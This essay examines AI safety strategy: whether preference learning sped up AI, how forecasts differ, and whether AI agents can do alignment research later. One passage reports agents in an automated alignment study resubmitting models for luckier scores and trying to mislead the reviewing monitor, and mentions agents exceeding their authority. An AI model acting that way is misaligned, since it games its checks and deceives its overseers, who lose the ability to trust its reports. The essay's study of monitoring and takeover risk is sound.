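A more serious charge is that preference learning did harm because it worked. GPT-3 was capable but awkward to use, since it continued the text it was given and often didn't do what the user wanted. Preference learning helped turn such models into products that millions of people would use. ChatGPT's success then attracted investment and competitors, which left less time to solve the harder safety problems.

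In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (2023), Christiano wrote that he thought researchers couldn't productively study harder problems without first trying the simple solution, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). He also argued that RLHF had mattered little to companies' profits up to then, because training a model to imitate good answers works nearly as well, and that somebody would certainly have developed it by the time it mattered more. Holding it back might only have hidden what the models could do, making progress seem more sudden when people found out.

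Some evidence supports his point about imitation. In Ouyang's comparison, models trained only to imitate good answers were much better than GPT-3, and preference learning improved them further. In 2023 Chunting Zhou and colleagues trained a model called LIMA on just 1,000 carefully chosen examples, without preference learning. In 43 per cent of comparisons, people rated its answers as good as or better than GPT-4's. A chatbot without preference learning could therefore have been quite good in 2022, though we can't tell whether it would have caused the same excitement.

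Even a small acceleration of AI could mean that much less safety work gets done. Suppose the number of safety researchers grows by 20 per cent a year and would reach 1,000 in the last year before transformative AI, for a total of about 6,000 person-years of work. If AI arrives a year sooner, the last and largest year is lost, and the total falls to 5,000. A research result that brought AI forward by a year would therefore have to save 1,000 person-years of safety work to make up for it. However, ChatGPT also brought safety to the attention of students, funders and governments. If that attention raised the reduced total by 20 per cent, it would cancel the loss.

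These numbers are invented, and the people ChatGPT attracted may have been less useful than an extra year with better models to study. But the example shows that Christiano's critics and defenders need to estimate both effects, each of which may matter more than the method's own usefulness.

### The laboratories

Early concern about AI may also have helped create the companies now racing to build it. In 2010, DeepMind's founders used the Singularity Summit, a conference MIRI co-hosted, to approach the investor Peter Thiel, who became one of their first backers. Elon Musk and Sam Altman helped found OpenAI in 2015, partly because they feared what would happen if Google alone controlled advanced AI. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017 in the hope of influencing its approach to safety. Amodei, Olah and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021, largely because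 of safety concerns.

In February 2023 Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate AGI. He said that Yudkowsky had interested many people in AGI, helped DeepMind get funding and been critical to the decision to start OpenAI. The claim isn't absurd, though Altman may have been teasing a critic.

Language models would probably have arrived without OpenAI, but the race to sell them might have started later. Google started a deep-learning group in 2011, Facebook opened an AI laboratory in 2013, and Google researchers invented the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, in 2017. But Google, which had an impressive chatbot before ChatGPT appeared, chose not to release it to the public and hurried to release one only afterwards.

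The founders of these companies could also argue that, if somebody is going to build powerful AI, it is better for the leaders to include people who worry about safety, because they can study the most advanced systems and set an example for their rivals. This defence works only if the extra caution does more good than the extra competition does harm. MIRI plainly doesn't believe this, since it now campaigns to stop the race altogether.

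If Altman is even partly right, a few worried people with little money had enormous influence over a technology before they knew what form it would take. This is strong evidence that such influence is possible, but poor evidence that early work helps, because they moved events in a direction that many of them did not intend. In Garfinkel's terms, they found something that could go either way but could not foresee which way they were pushing it.

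The flexibility of general-purpose resources is also a drawback, because someone who learns about advanced AI from a book on its dangers can use that knowledge to build it.

### A field for governing AI

When Ord met Allan Dafoe around 2016, AI governance was barely a concept. Two years later Dafoe published *AI Governance: A Research Agenda* at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, where he led a small group that became the Centre for the Governance of AI. The agenda covered how AI might develop, how countries and companies would compete over it, and what good institutions for it would look like. Few of these questions depended on whether the systems would be robots, game players or chatbots.

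The field had people and ideas ready when governments wanted them in 2023. One idea was to regulate the largest models by the amount of computing used to train them, since officials can estimate this before anybody knows what a model can do. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. A US executive order of October 2023 set a reporting threshold of 10^26, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

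Such thresholds are based on their own assumption about the form of AI, that a model's power depends mainly on how much computing is used to train it. Newer models also gain ability by computing for longer before they answer, and training thresholds don't include that computing.

Europe would have regulated AI without the AI safety field. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, with no special rules for general-purpose models. Legislators added them during the negotiations, which were still under way when ChatGPT appeared. ChatGPT alone would surely have put the subject on the agenda. Safety specialists probably had more influence over what the rules said than over whether there would be any. MIRI, for example, took part in the working groups on the Act's code of practice in 2024 and 2025, and tried to make the rules more relevant to AI systems that pursue goals nobody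 intended.

We don't know yet whether these rules have prevented any serious harm. But the timing was good, because the seven years between Ord's meeting with Dafoe and the rush of 2023 were long enough to train people and short enough that they had not all moved on to something else. Anyone who knew when the rush would come and followed Hanson's rule of building a field only as far ahead as necessary would have chosen roughly this schedule. Nobody knew, so those who started in 2016 were partly lucky.

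### Was Ord's advice right?

In 2014 Ord recommended that people worried about the greatest risks spend the next decade mainly on growth, self-improvement and course setting, and leave most research on specific risks until later. For AI, he relied on a survey whose median respondent gave human-level AI an even chance of arriving by 2040, which seemed to leave plenty of time.

In the same survey, Müller and Bostrom also asked for the year by which human-level AI had a 10 per cent chance of arriving, and the median answer was 2022. On these figures, there was at least a one-in-ten chance that AI would arrive before Ord's decade of preparation was over. This doesn't make his advice wrong, because a plan that suits nine cases in ten may still be the best one, and he did allow for some early research. But a planner who looked only at the median would overlook much of the risk.

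In some ways the record supports him. MIRI's work aimed most directly at future machines has had the least practical use, while its early efforts to interest people in the problem helped bring in a major funder. The governance field is a success for growth and course setting, at least judging by its size and influence.

Preference learning is the main exception. This research addressed a specific risk just three years into Ord's decade and was in use five years later. However, Christiano and colleagues tested their method on learning systems that already existed, so they were less nearsighted than someone designing safeguards for an imaginary machine. Their success also supports Hanson's preference for concrete designs, but it counts against a rule that research should wait until a particular year.

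A reader had raised a related objection soon after Ord published. The reader argued that people who do interesting research attract others who want to do research, while people who only talk about it attract those who like to talk. The reader added that research teaches things that planning can't, and that a movement that saves its efforts for later may have fallen apart by then. The field's history fits the first point fairly well. *Concrete Problems* and the preference experiments gave machine-learning researchers something to join, so this work contributed to the field's growth as well as its research.

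In January 2026 the Effective Altruism Forum attached a poll to the essay, asking whether the movement should have invested more in community growth over the previous decade at the expense of research. Three respondents explained their answers. One complained of a shortage of talent and power but seemed reluctant to be very confident, because the decade had been "a pretty marked success". Another thought it might have been worth investing in growth as the School for Moral Ambition has, and suggested working with that organisation and perhaps helping to fund it. The third based her answer largely on her view that people who expect AI soon have too much influence on the discussion.

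These comments are very weak evidence about whether Ord was right. The question covered all of effective altruism, including its work on poverty and animals, so someone could want faster growth in those areas and still be glad of all the time spent on AI safety research. It also treated growth and research as alternatives, though the research itself had attracted many of the researchers. The poll reached people who were still reading the movement's forum in 2026, so those who had left, or who might have joined with better recruiting, were much less likely to answer.

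## What should people do while forecasts run from a few years to many decades?

Someone planning ten years of AI safety work today has more forecasts to consult than Ord had in 2014, but the forecasts still disagree by decades. Kokotajlo now leads the AI Futures Project, which publishes probability distributions instead of single dates. In *Broad Timelines* (March 2026), Ord reproduced one of Kokotajlo's distributions beside his own. Metaculus, a website where anyone can make predictions, had between 1,800 and 1,900 forecasters on each of its two main questions about general AI in July 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute surveys experts and "superforecasters", people with unusually good records of prediction. Its latest results are in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

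| Forecaster | What has to exist | Even chance by |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general" AI, which can pass for a person in typed conversation, do well in a school maths exam and master an old video game | August 2028 |
| Kokotajlo, early 2026 | AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 2030 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "General" AI, which must pass harder tests and also assemble a model car | October 2032 |
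| Ord, March 2026 | AI that could take over the world if its goals were wrong, and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress | 2038 |
| Superforecasters, spring 2026 | AI better than nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2047, if it arrives before 2100 |
| Experts, spring 2026 | The same | 2050, if it arrives before 2100 |

Some of the disagreement is about definitions. A system could satisfy the first Metaculus question and still be useless for running a company or a laboratory. The condition on the last two dates also matters, because the median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that such AI would exist before 2100. The chance of having it by 2050 is therefore closer to 40 per cent than to 50.

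The single dates also don't show how unsure each forecaster is. Kokotajlo's most likely year is 2028, but he gives only a 27 per cent chance of arrival by then, and his 80 per cent interval (which leaves out a tenth of the probability at each end) runs from 2027 to some time after 2050. Ord's interval runs from 3 years to 100. Kokotajlo's distribution puts 28 per cent on the current American presidential term, 35 per cent on the next, 13 per cent on the one after that, and 24 per cent on all later terms, so a planner who prepared only for the next term, the most likely one, would probably be preparing for the wrong term.

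### Why Ord plans for many dates

Ord concludes that people should have broad timelines rather than short or long ones. Well-informed people disagree, so anyone who settles on a narrow range of years has to believe that most of the others are mistaken. The forecasters' own distributions are also wide enough to overlap a good deal. In 2023 Kokotajlo, Ajeya Cotra and Ege Erdil each forecast when AI could replace 99 per cent of fully remote jobs. Their medians were far apart, but their curves had the same general shape. Kokotajlo has since moved his dates later, and Erdil has moved his earlier.

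Someone who knew which forecaster was best could do better by ignoring the others, but people confident in a single date have often been wrong. The average Metaculus forecast for AGI fell from about 50 years away to about 5 within five years.

Ord warns against two ways of misusing the uncertainty. A minister who hears that experts can't agree may plan for whichever credible date is most convenient. Ord compares this to a mayor who learns that the local volcano has a 20 per cent chance of erupting next year, and carries on as if it won't erupt, because the experts find that credible too. The minister may instead wait until the experts agree. Ord thinks they probably won't until the events are already happening, when only crude, hurried responses will be left.

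In a July 2026 interview, he extended the volcano analogy. If the volcano may erupt within a year, the town needs an evacuation plan, because there is no time to build anything. If it may not erupt for ten years, the town should also start on earthworks to divert the lava. The same person doesn't have to do both jobs, but someone should be working on each.

He wants governments, universities and civil society to do much more about the possibility that advanced AI arrives early, the scenario the world is least prepared for. He suspects that people already working on AI risk focus too much on that scenario and neglect projects that take five years or more to produce results.

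### The book that might come out too late

Ord's main example is whether to write another book. He reckons that a book takes about five years to have a real effect, counting the time to plan it, find a publisher, write it, wait for publication and let people read it. He puts the chance of transformative AI arriving within those five years at about one in five. If the book is worthless when AI arrives first and keeps its full value otherwise, its expected value is

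0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × full value = 80 per cent of full value

So the risk of being too late is a reason for Ord to drop the book only if he could do something else worth at least 80 per cent as much. He once assumed that there was no time for another book, but now thinks he gave that argument too much weight.

The result depends less on Ord's forecast than one might expect. Kokotajlo's dates, which are for a somewhat different threshold, would remove a little over half of the book's value, so it would still be worth writing if it were otherwise three times as good as the author's next-best project. Ord thinks gaps of that size between projects are fairly common. He guesses that if someone's best option takes five to ten years to pay off, it will still be the best about half the time after allowing for an early arrival.

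Fewer people work on AI safety and governance now than probably will later, so direct work done today may be worth more than the same work done later. Ord says this effect is sometimes larger than the risk of finishing too late.

Suppose the field grows by 20 per cent a year and a contribution that enlarges it by 1 per cent today leaves it 1 per cent larger for good, as in Cotton-Barratt's second calculation. In five years the field will be about 2.5 times as big, so the same contribution will enlarge it by only about 0.4 per cent. This reduces the book's value far more than the one-in-five chance of being late does. With both discounts, the book keeps about a third of its value and has to be roughly three times as good as direct work today. If early contributions don't make the field grow, the discount for the field's growth mostly disappears.

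Projects that grow by themselves can overcome a threefold handicap. In 2009, Ord and MacAskill launched Giving What We Can, whose members pledge part of their income to effective charities. Seventeen years later it had more than 10,000 members. But Ord chose a successful example, and most new organisations don't grow like that.

### If it arrives late, who will be in charge?

If transformative AI arrives in 2028, the United States will probably have the same president, and the same few companies will probably lead the industry. By 2035 there will have been two more presidential elections. A financial bubble may have burst and ruined today's leading companies. American export controls may have pushed China into building its own strong chip industry, or China may have invaded Taiwan and cut off the West's main supply of chips. Unemployment caused by AI may have made strict regulation popular.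 Ord doesn't predict any one of these events, but he expects nine years to bring changes on that scale, since the previous nine included a pandemic and the invasion of Ukraine.

For this reason Ord is less enthusiastic about plans that depend on particular companies or politicians. A safety researcher who gives up a principle to please today's leading laboratory may find that another laboratory leads when it matters. Plans that look hopeless now may also become possible. Ord gives the example of a European or international alternative to an American AI project, which would be pointless if AI were two years away but might be the most important thing to build if it were ten years away.

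Forecasters can damage their own position in the same way. Ord expects that in 2027 some people will declare the whole subject discredited, because many of them took the title of *AI 2027*, a scenario Kokotajlo co-wrote, as a firm prediction. A reader asked below the essay why the scenario hadn't used a later date, since its writers' medians were later. Lifland, one of those writers, explained that 2027 had been Kokotajlo's median when they began, and that changing a nearly finished draft would have been a lot of work.

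Staying independent of today's leaders is a disadvantage if AI arrives early, because those leaders will then be making the decisions. The person best placed to influence them may be someone who has spent the previous two years being useful to them.

### The case for concentrating on early dates

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, agreed with much of the essay but replied that most people should still focus on an early arrival. He gave several reasons:

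- The work is easier to aim, because less will have changed by the time people need it.
- An early arrival is more dangerous, and he thinks most work achieves more where the danger is greater.
- People think more clearly about concrete, nearby problems.
- Work aimed at an early arrival is usually still useful if AI comes late, whereas work aimed at a late arrival helps less if AI comes early.

He also thinks an early arrival is more likely than Ord does. He gave about a 25 per cent chance that AI would fully automate AI research and development within two and a half years, and 50 per cent within five. The two forecasts conflict less than they appear to, because they are for different milestones. Ord has suggested that even a superintelligent system might need between six months and twenty years of experience before it could do the most senior jobs.

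Comparing two imaginary projects, one quick and one slow, shows which of these claims matter most. Suppose the quick project is worth 2 units if AI arrives within five years and 0.5 if it arrives later. The slow project is worth nothing if AI arrives within five years and 1 unit if it arrives later.

| Assumptions | Quick project | Slow project |
|---|---|---|
| 20% chance of early arrival | 0.8 | 0.8 |
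| 50% chance of early arrival | 1.25 | 0.5 |
| 20% chance, but the quick project is worth only 0.2 if AI is late | 0.56 | 0.8 |
| 20% chance, but the slow project triples in value by growing | 0.8 | 2.4 |
| 50% chance, and the slow project triples | 1.25 | 1.5 |

With Ord's one-in-five chance of early arrival, the two projects are equally good. With an even chance, the quick project is two and a half times as good, unless the slow one's benefits multiply. So the disagreement depends on the arrival date, on how well quick work carries over, and on whether the slow project's benefits do multiply. They may for a programme that trains ten people who each train others, but probably won't for a report that takes six years to write.

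The history of the field gives some support to Greenblatt's view of how early safety work carries over to later systems. Preference learning carried over from the programs of 2017 to later language models, while MIRI's mathematics has had little practical use. But two cases are too few to show what usually happens.

Another reader doubted Greenblatt's claim that such work does little harm if AI turns out to be far away, pointing out that AI companies justify building more powerful systems by arguing that AI is coming soon and that careful people should lead its development. A third commenter didn't think Greenblatt was addressing those companies' employees. Greenblatt's argument is stronger for someone testing today's models for dangerous behaviour than for someone founding a laboratory to build better ones.

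### Does the answer depend on the kind of work?

The counter-argument Greenblatt found most persuasive was that if much of the work should go into making the future better, not just preventing a disaster, then late arrivals may offer more leverage. He doubted both parts of this argument but was very unsure.

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) had explored this idea two months before Ord's essay. It compares worlds in which AI research becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. It also separates two ways of helping. The value of work that prevents AI from taking over is

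reduction in the risk of takeover × value of the future if there is no takeover

while the value of work that improves the future in other ways, such as preventing a coup carried out with AI, is

improvement in the future × chance that there is no takeover

People who argue about dates often compare how much they could reduce the risk of AI takeover on each timeline, but not how much avoiding takeover would be worth. Someone may be able to reduce the risk more if AI comes in 2027, because so few others will have had time to help. But avoiding an AI takeover is worth less if a tiny group would then seize power anyway.

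Two Forethought researchers each estimated the value of the future by multiplying four guesses: the chances of avoiding an extreme concentration of power, of avoiding other catastrophes, of power going to people with good enough values, and of those people not going badly wrong later. One got 0.21 for arrival in 2027 and 0.27 for 2035. The other got 0.044 and 0.068. The first researcher's estimates were roughly four to five times the second's, but both rated 2035 higher, by 29 and 54 per cent. On these figures, reducing the risk of takeover by 1 percentage point in a 2035 world is worth as much as reducing it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points in a 2027 world.

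Forethought thinks experienced researchers and policy specialists can plausibly beat that ratio, so they should focus on the near date. Funders should plan for a date closer to 2035, because a year or two is too short to train people or set up organisations that could use tens of billions of dollars well. People who want to improve the future in other ways should focus on 2045, because a takeover is less likely then and their work is more likely to matter.

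The note's numbers are weak, and by its own account, estimating on a different day could have put 2027 ahead. But the distinction between types of work still holds, and it removes some of the conflict between Ord and Greenblatt, because an engineer who can test a model this month and a donor with a large fortune can agree on every probability and still prepare for different years.

### Could AI do the safety research later?

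Hanson advised people to wait partly because later researchers would have better tools. AI may now be such a tool. If it can soon do safety research for a fraction of the price, much of the work people are doing today could turn out to have been better left for AI to do.

In August 2026 Anthropic published the most direct test of this idea so far, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 to correct ten known faults in small language models, including deception, *sycophancy* (agreeing with a user who is wrong) and obeying instructions hidden in a document.

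For each fault, the procedure was as follows:

1. Four agents surveyed the published research.
2. Five others worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each proposed a training method, wrote a short paper describing it and submitted the code to an AI monitor.
3. If the monitor approved, the agent trained the model for about 30 minutes on one specialised chip.
4. A separate program scored the result on three to five public tests, and the agents read each other's results before trying again.

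The agents could not copy the behaviour of a stronger model or train on the test questions. The researchers also rejected any method that made the model clearly worse at general knowledge, arithmetic or following instructions.

The score was the share of the gap to perfection that a method closed:

(new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

A model whose score rises from 60 to 90 out of 100 has closed 75 per cent of its gap to 100. The researchers combined the tests with a geometric mean, which multiplies the shares together and takes a root. If a method closes 90 per cent of the gap on two tests and none of it on a third, the ordinary average is 60 per cent but the geometric mean is zero. An agent therefore couldn't succeed by concentrating on the easy tests.

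The agents closed between 26 and 96 per cent of the gap, depending on the fault. For all ten faults, the top method also improved the model's score on a test the agents had never seen, and the methods chosen for further trials still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety had up to eight hours each to propose a method. They covered seven of the faults. On all seven, the agents found a method that beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. On deception, the agents closed an average of 85 per cent of the gap, while six human proposals closed 20 per cent.

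The comparison favours the agents because they could see their scores and try again, while the humans submitted an idea and never learned how it scored. The agents' figure is also the best of about 150 attempts, so some of it is luck. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both points and conclude that agents can search for promising methods on a larger scale than people can, leaving people to refine them.

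An agent's model fees were still far lower than a researcher's pay, at about $4 an hour compared with $150. Not counting the chips, five agents running for 48 hours would cost about $960, less than the $1,200 that one researcher earned for eight hours.

In a further trial, a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, produced training data for an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of Anthropic's safety training. After about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 had raised the early version's score on a safety audit to 65 per cent, compared with 72 per cent for the version Anthropic released. A company would need an existing model to help align its successor, and this trial is closer to that. But Sonnet 5 was trying to raise the score on that same audit, so the audit can't show how much safer the model became in other respects.

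### What the agents needed from people

People had already spent years building good tests for each fault, and without those tests the agents would have had no target. The agents also relied on published methods. On sycophancy, 98 per cent of their proposals built on one technique from a 2023 paper. When the researchers removed the survey of earlier research, the share of the gap closed on sycophancy fell from 29 to 21 per cent, though they ran each version only once.

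Human advice during the experiment, by contrast, made no visible difference. Thirty runs that started from a researcher's idea did about as well as thirty in which the agents chose their own direction. So early human work helped by producing tests and a literature, and much less by telling the agents what to try.

A monitor caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 per cent. In most of these, the agents resubmitted the same model, hoping for a luckier score, but in eight they tried to mislead the reviewer about a forbidden plan. The monitor was the same model as the agents and may have missed other cases. After the incidents of 2026, in which agents exceeded their authority under test, nobody should assume that more capable agents will cheat as clumsily.

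Much alignment research has no test that gives a reliable score. Aleksandr Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that AI agents could produce a convincing but badly wrong case that a system is safe, even if none of them intends harm. When agents learn to satisfy human reviewers, the mistakes that remain will mostly be those that reviewers don't notice. The agents may also make mistakes that people aren't used to looking for, or use arguments that nobody can follow.

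Copies of one model may also share blind spots. If three independent reviewers each have a 30 per cent chance of missing an error, the chance that all three miss it is 2.7 per cent. If the reviewers are copies that always fail together, the chance is still 30 per cent. A company with a million AI researchers may therefore have much less protection against error than it would if they were independent.

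### How long would the cheap labour last?

AI that does safety research cheaply can also do the research that makes AI more powerful. Ajeya Cotra, who worked on AI safety research and grants at Open Philanthropy and has since joined METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, discussed this problem with Wiblin in October 2025. She said every leading AI company had essentially the same plan of using early powerful systems to make later ones safe.

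She thinks the principle is sound. Criminals use cars and computers, but so do the police. But people had decades to adapt to cars, and she worries that the period between AI automating its own research and the arrival of systems too powerful to control might be very short. The interview summary gives an estimate of perhaps a year or less, while she herself says it might be 12 months, two years or six.

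During that period, companies would have to move a lot of AI labour from making systems more capable to alignment, defence against cyberattacks and engineered diseases, and better collective decisions. No company had said what share it would move, according to the summary, and each would face pressure to keep up with its rivals.

The share of AI research devoted to safety could matter more than any improvement in technique. Suppose AI systems can do 10,000 person-years of research during a 12-month window. A company that gives safety 2 per cent of this gets 200 person-years of safety research, while one that gives it half gets 5,000. If the company spends the first four months deciding what to do, it loses a third of either total. People can settle both the share and the plan in advance. They can't leave these decisions to the AI systems, because the systems will work on whatever their owners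 choose.

Outsiders also need to know when the window opens. Cotra wants companies to report their best internal test scores every three months, even if the model that earned them is unreleased. She would like to know how much of their code is both written and reviewed by AI systems, since this shows how far the companies have begun to trust AI with decisions.

Even a long window may not be enough for some research. Chen and colleagues could test hundreds of ideas because each took half an hour on one chip. They warn that more serious faults may appear only when an agent works for days at a time. Each experiment would then take days too, and safety could improve more slowly than capability, which is easier to measure.

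### Work that can't be left until then

In Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse ask which problems people could leave to superintelligent AI that shares their goals. They see limited value in preparing now for nanotechnology or for technology that reshapes human preferences, because they expect these to come late, when much better help is available. But they give several reasons why other preparation can't wait.

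Some dangers arrive before help is available. For example, people could use AI to seize power before AI could seize it alone, because a takeover is easier when people who already have some power are willing to take part.

The chance to deal with other problems ends well before they arrive. Countries are now setting norms for autonomous weapons, and these may affect how large their drone armies become. Some political work also takes years, however clever the advisers are. Governments have to negotiate treaties, politicians serve fixed terms, and a minister who has never studied the subject may not be able to learn it in the middle of a crisis.

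Agreements to share power are a particularly clear case for acting early. Suppose a country has a 20 per cent chance of winning a race to superintelligence and taking everything, but could instead agree beforehand to a guaranteed 20 per cent share. The expected share is the same. But if the benefit rises with, say, the square root of the share, the guarantee is worth √0.2, or about 0.45, and the gamble only 0.2. A rival with an 80 per cent chance of winning would prefer a guaranteed 80 per cent for the same reason, since √0.8 is about 0.89. Both should sign before the race ends, because afterwards the winner has no selfish reason to share. The example assumes that each side can make the other keep its promise, which is the hardest part.

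Early work can also affect how soon AI helps and whom it helps. Civil servants who handle secret material often can't use the best models because of security and procurement rules, which take time to change. MacAskill and Moorhouse also want people to decide in advance how an AI system should behave in a crisis, for example if a president orders it to do something that may violate the constitution.

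Some of this will be useful even if superintelligence takes fifty years to arrive, such as a civil service that can use modern software and a minister who understands AI. An agreement about dividing up power after a race may be obsolete by then, because different countries may be in the lead.

Putting these arguments together with Anthropic's results gives a rough way to sort the work.

| Task | Can it wait for AI researchers? | Why |
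|---|---|---|
| Correcting a known fault that good tests measure | Mostly | Agents already do this cheaply, and people can check the scores |
| Finding new faults and building tests for them | No | Agents need something to aim at |
| Learning to judge research that no test can score | No | People need this skill before they can trust the agents' work |
| Deciding what share of AI labour goes to safety | No | Companies will be under most pressure once the labour exists |
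| Treaties and agreements to share power | No | They take years, and the eventual winner may refuse |
| Training officials and changing the rules on their use of AI | No | People and institutions learn slowly |
| Detailed rules for settling other star systems | Mostly | People can agree to launch nothing until they have better advice |
| Safeguards for nanotechnology | Mostly | It will probably arrive after much better help |

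AI systems can still help with every task marked "no", for example by drafting a treaty or suggesting a test, but people have to start these tasks without waiting for AI that can do the whole job.

Even a task marked "mostly" isn't always worth leaving to future agents. Suppose it would take either a researcher or an agent 100 hours. At the rates in Anthropic's study, doing it now costs $15,000 and leaving it to an agent costs $400. If there is a 10 per cent chance that trustworthy agents won't be ready in time, waiting saves $14,600 but risks a tenth of whatever harm the work would have prevented. Waiting is then the better choice only if that harm is below $146,000, which is low for a serious failure in a system that millions of people use.

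But researchers are also scarce, and one who spends 100 hours on a task that an AI agent could do next year has 100 fewer hours for work that can't wait. MacAskill and Moorhouse still want a few people to become experts in the problems that can wait, including nanotechnology, because those problems could affect the others and somebody has to notice if one turns out to be more urgent than it looked.
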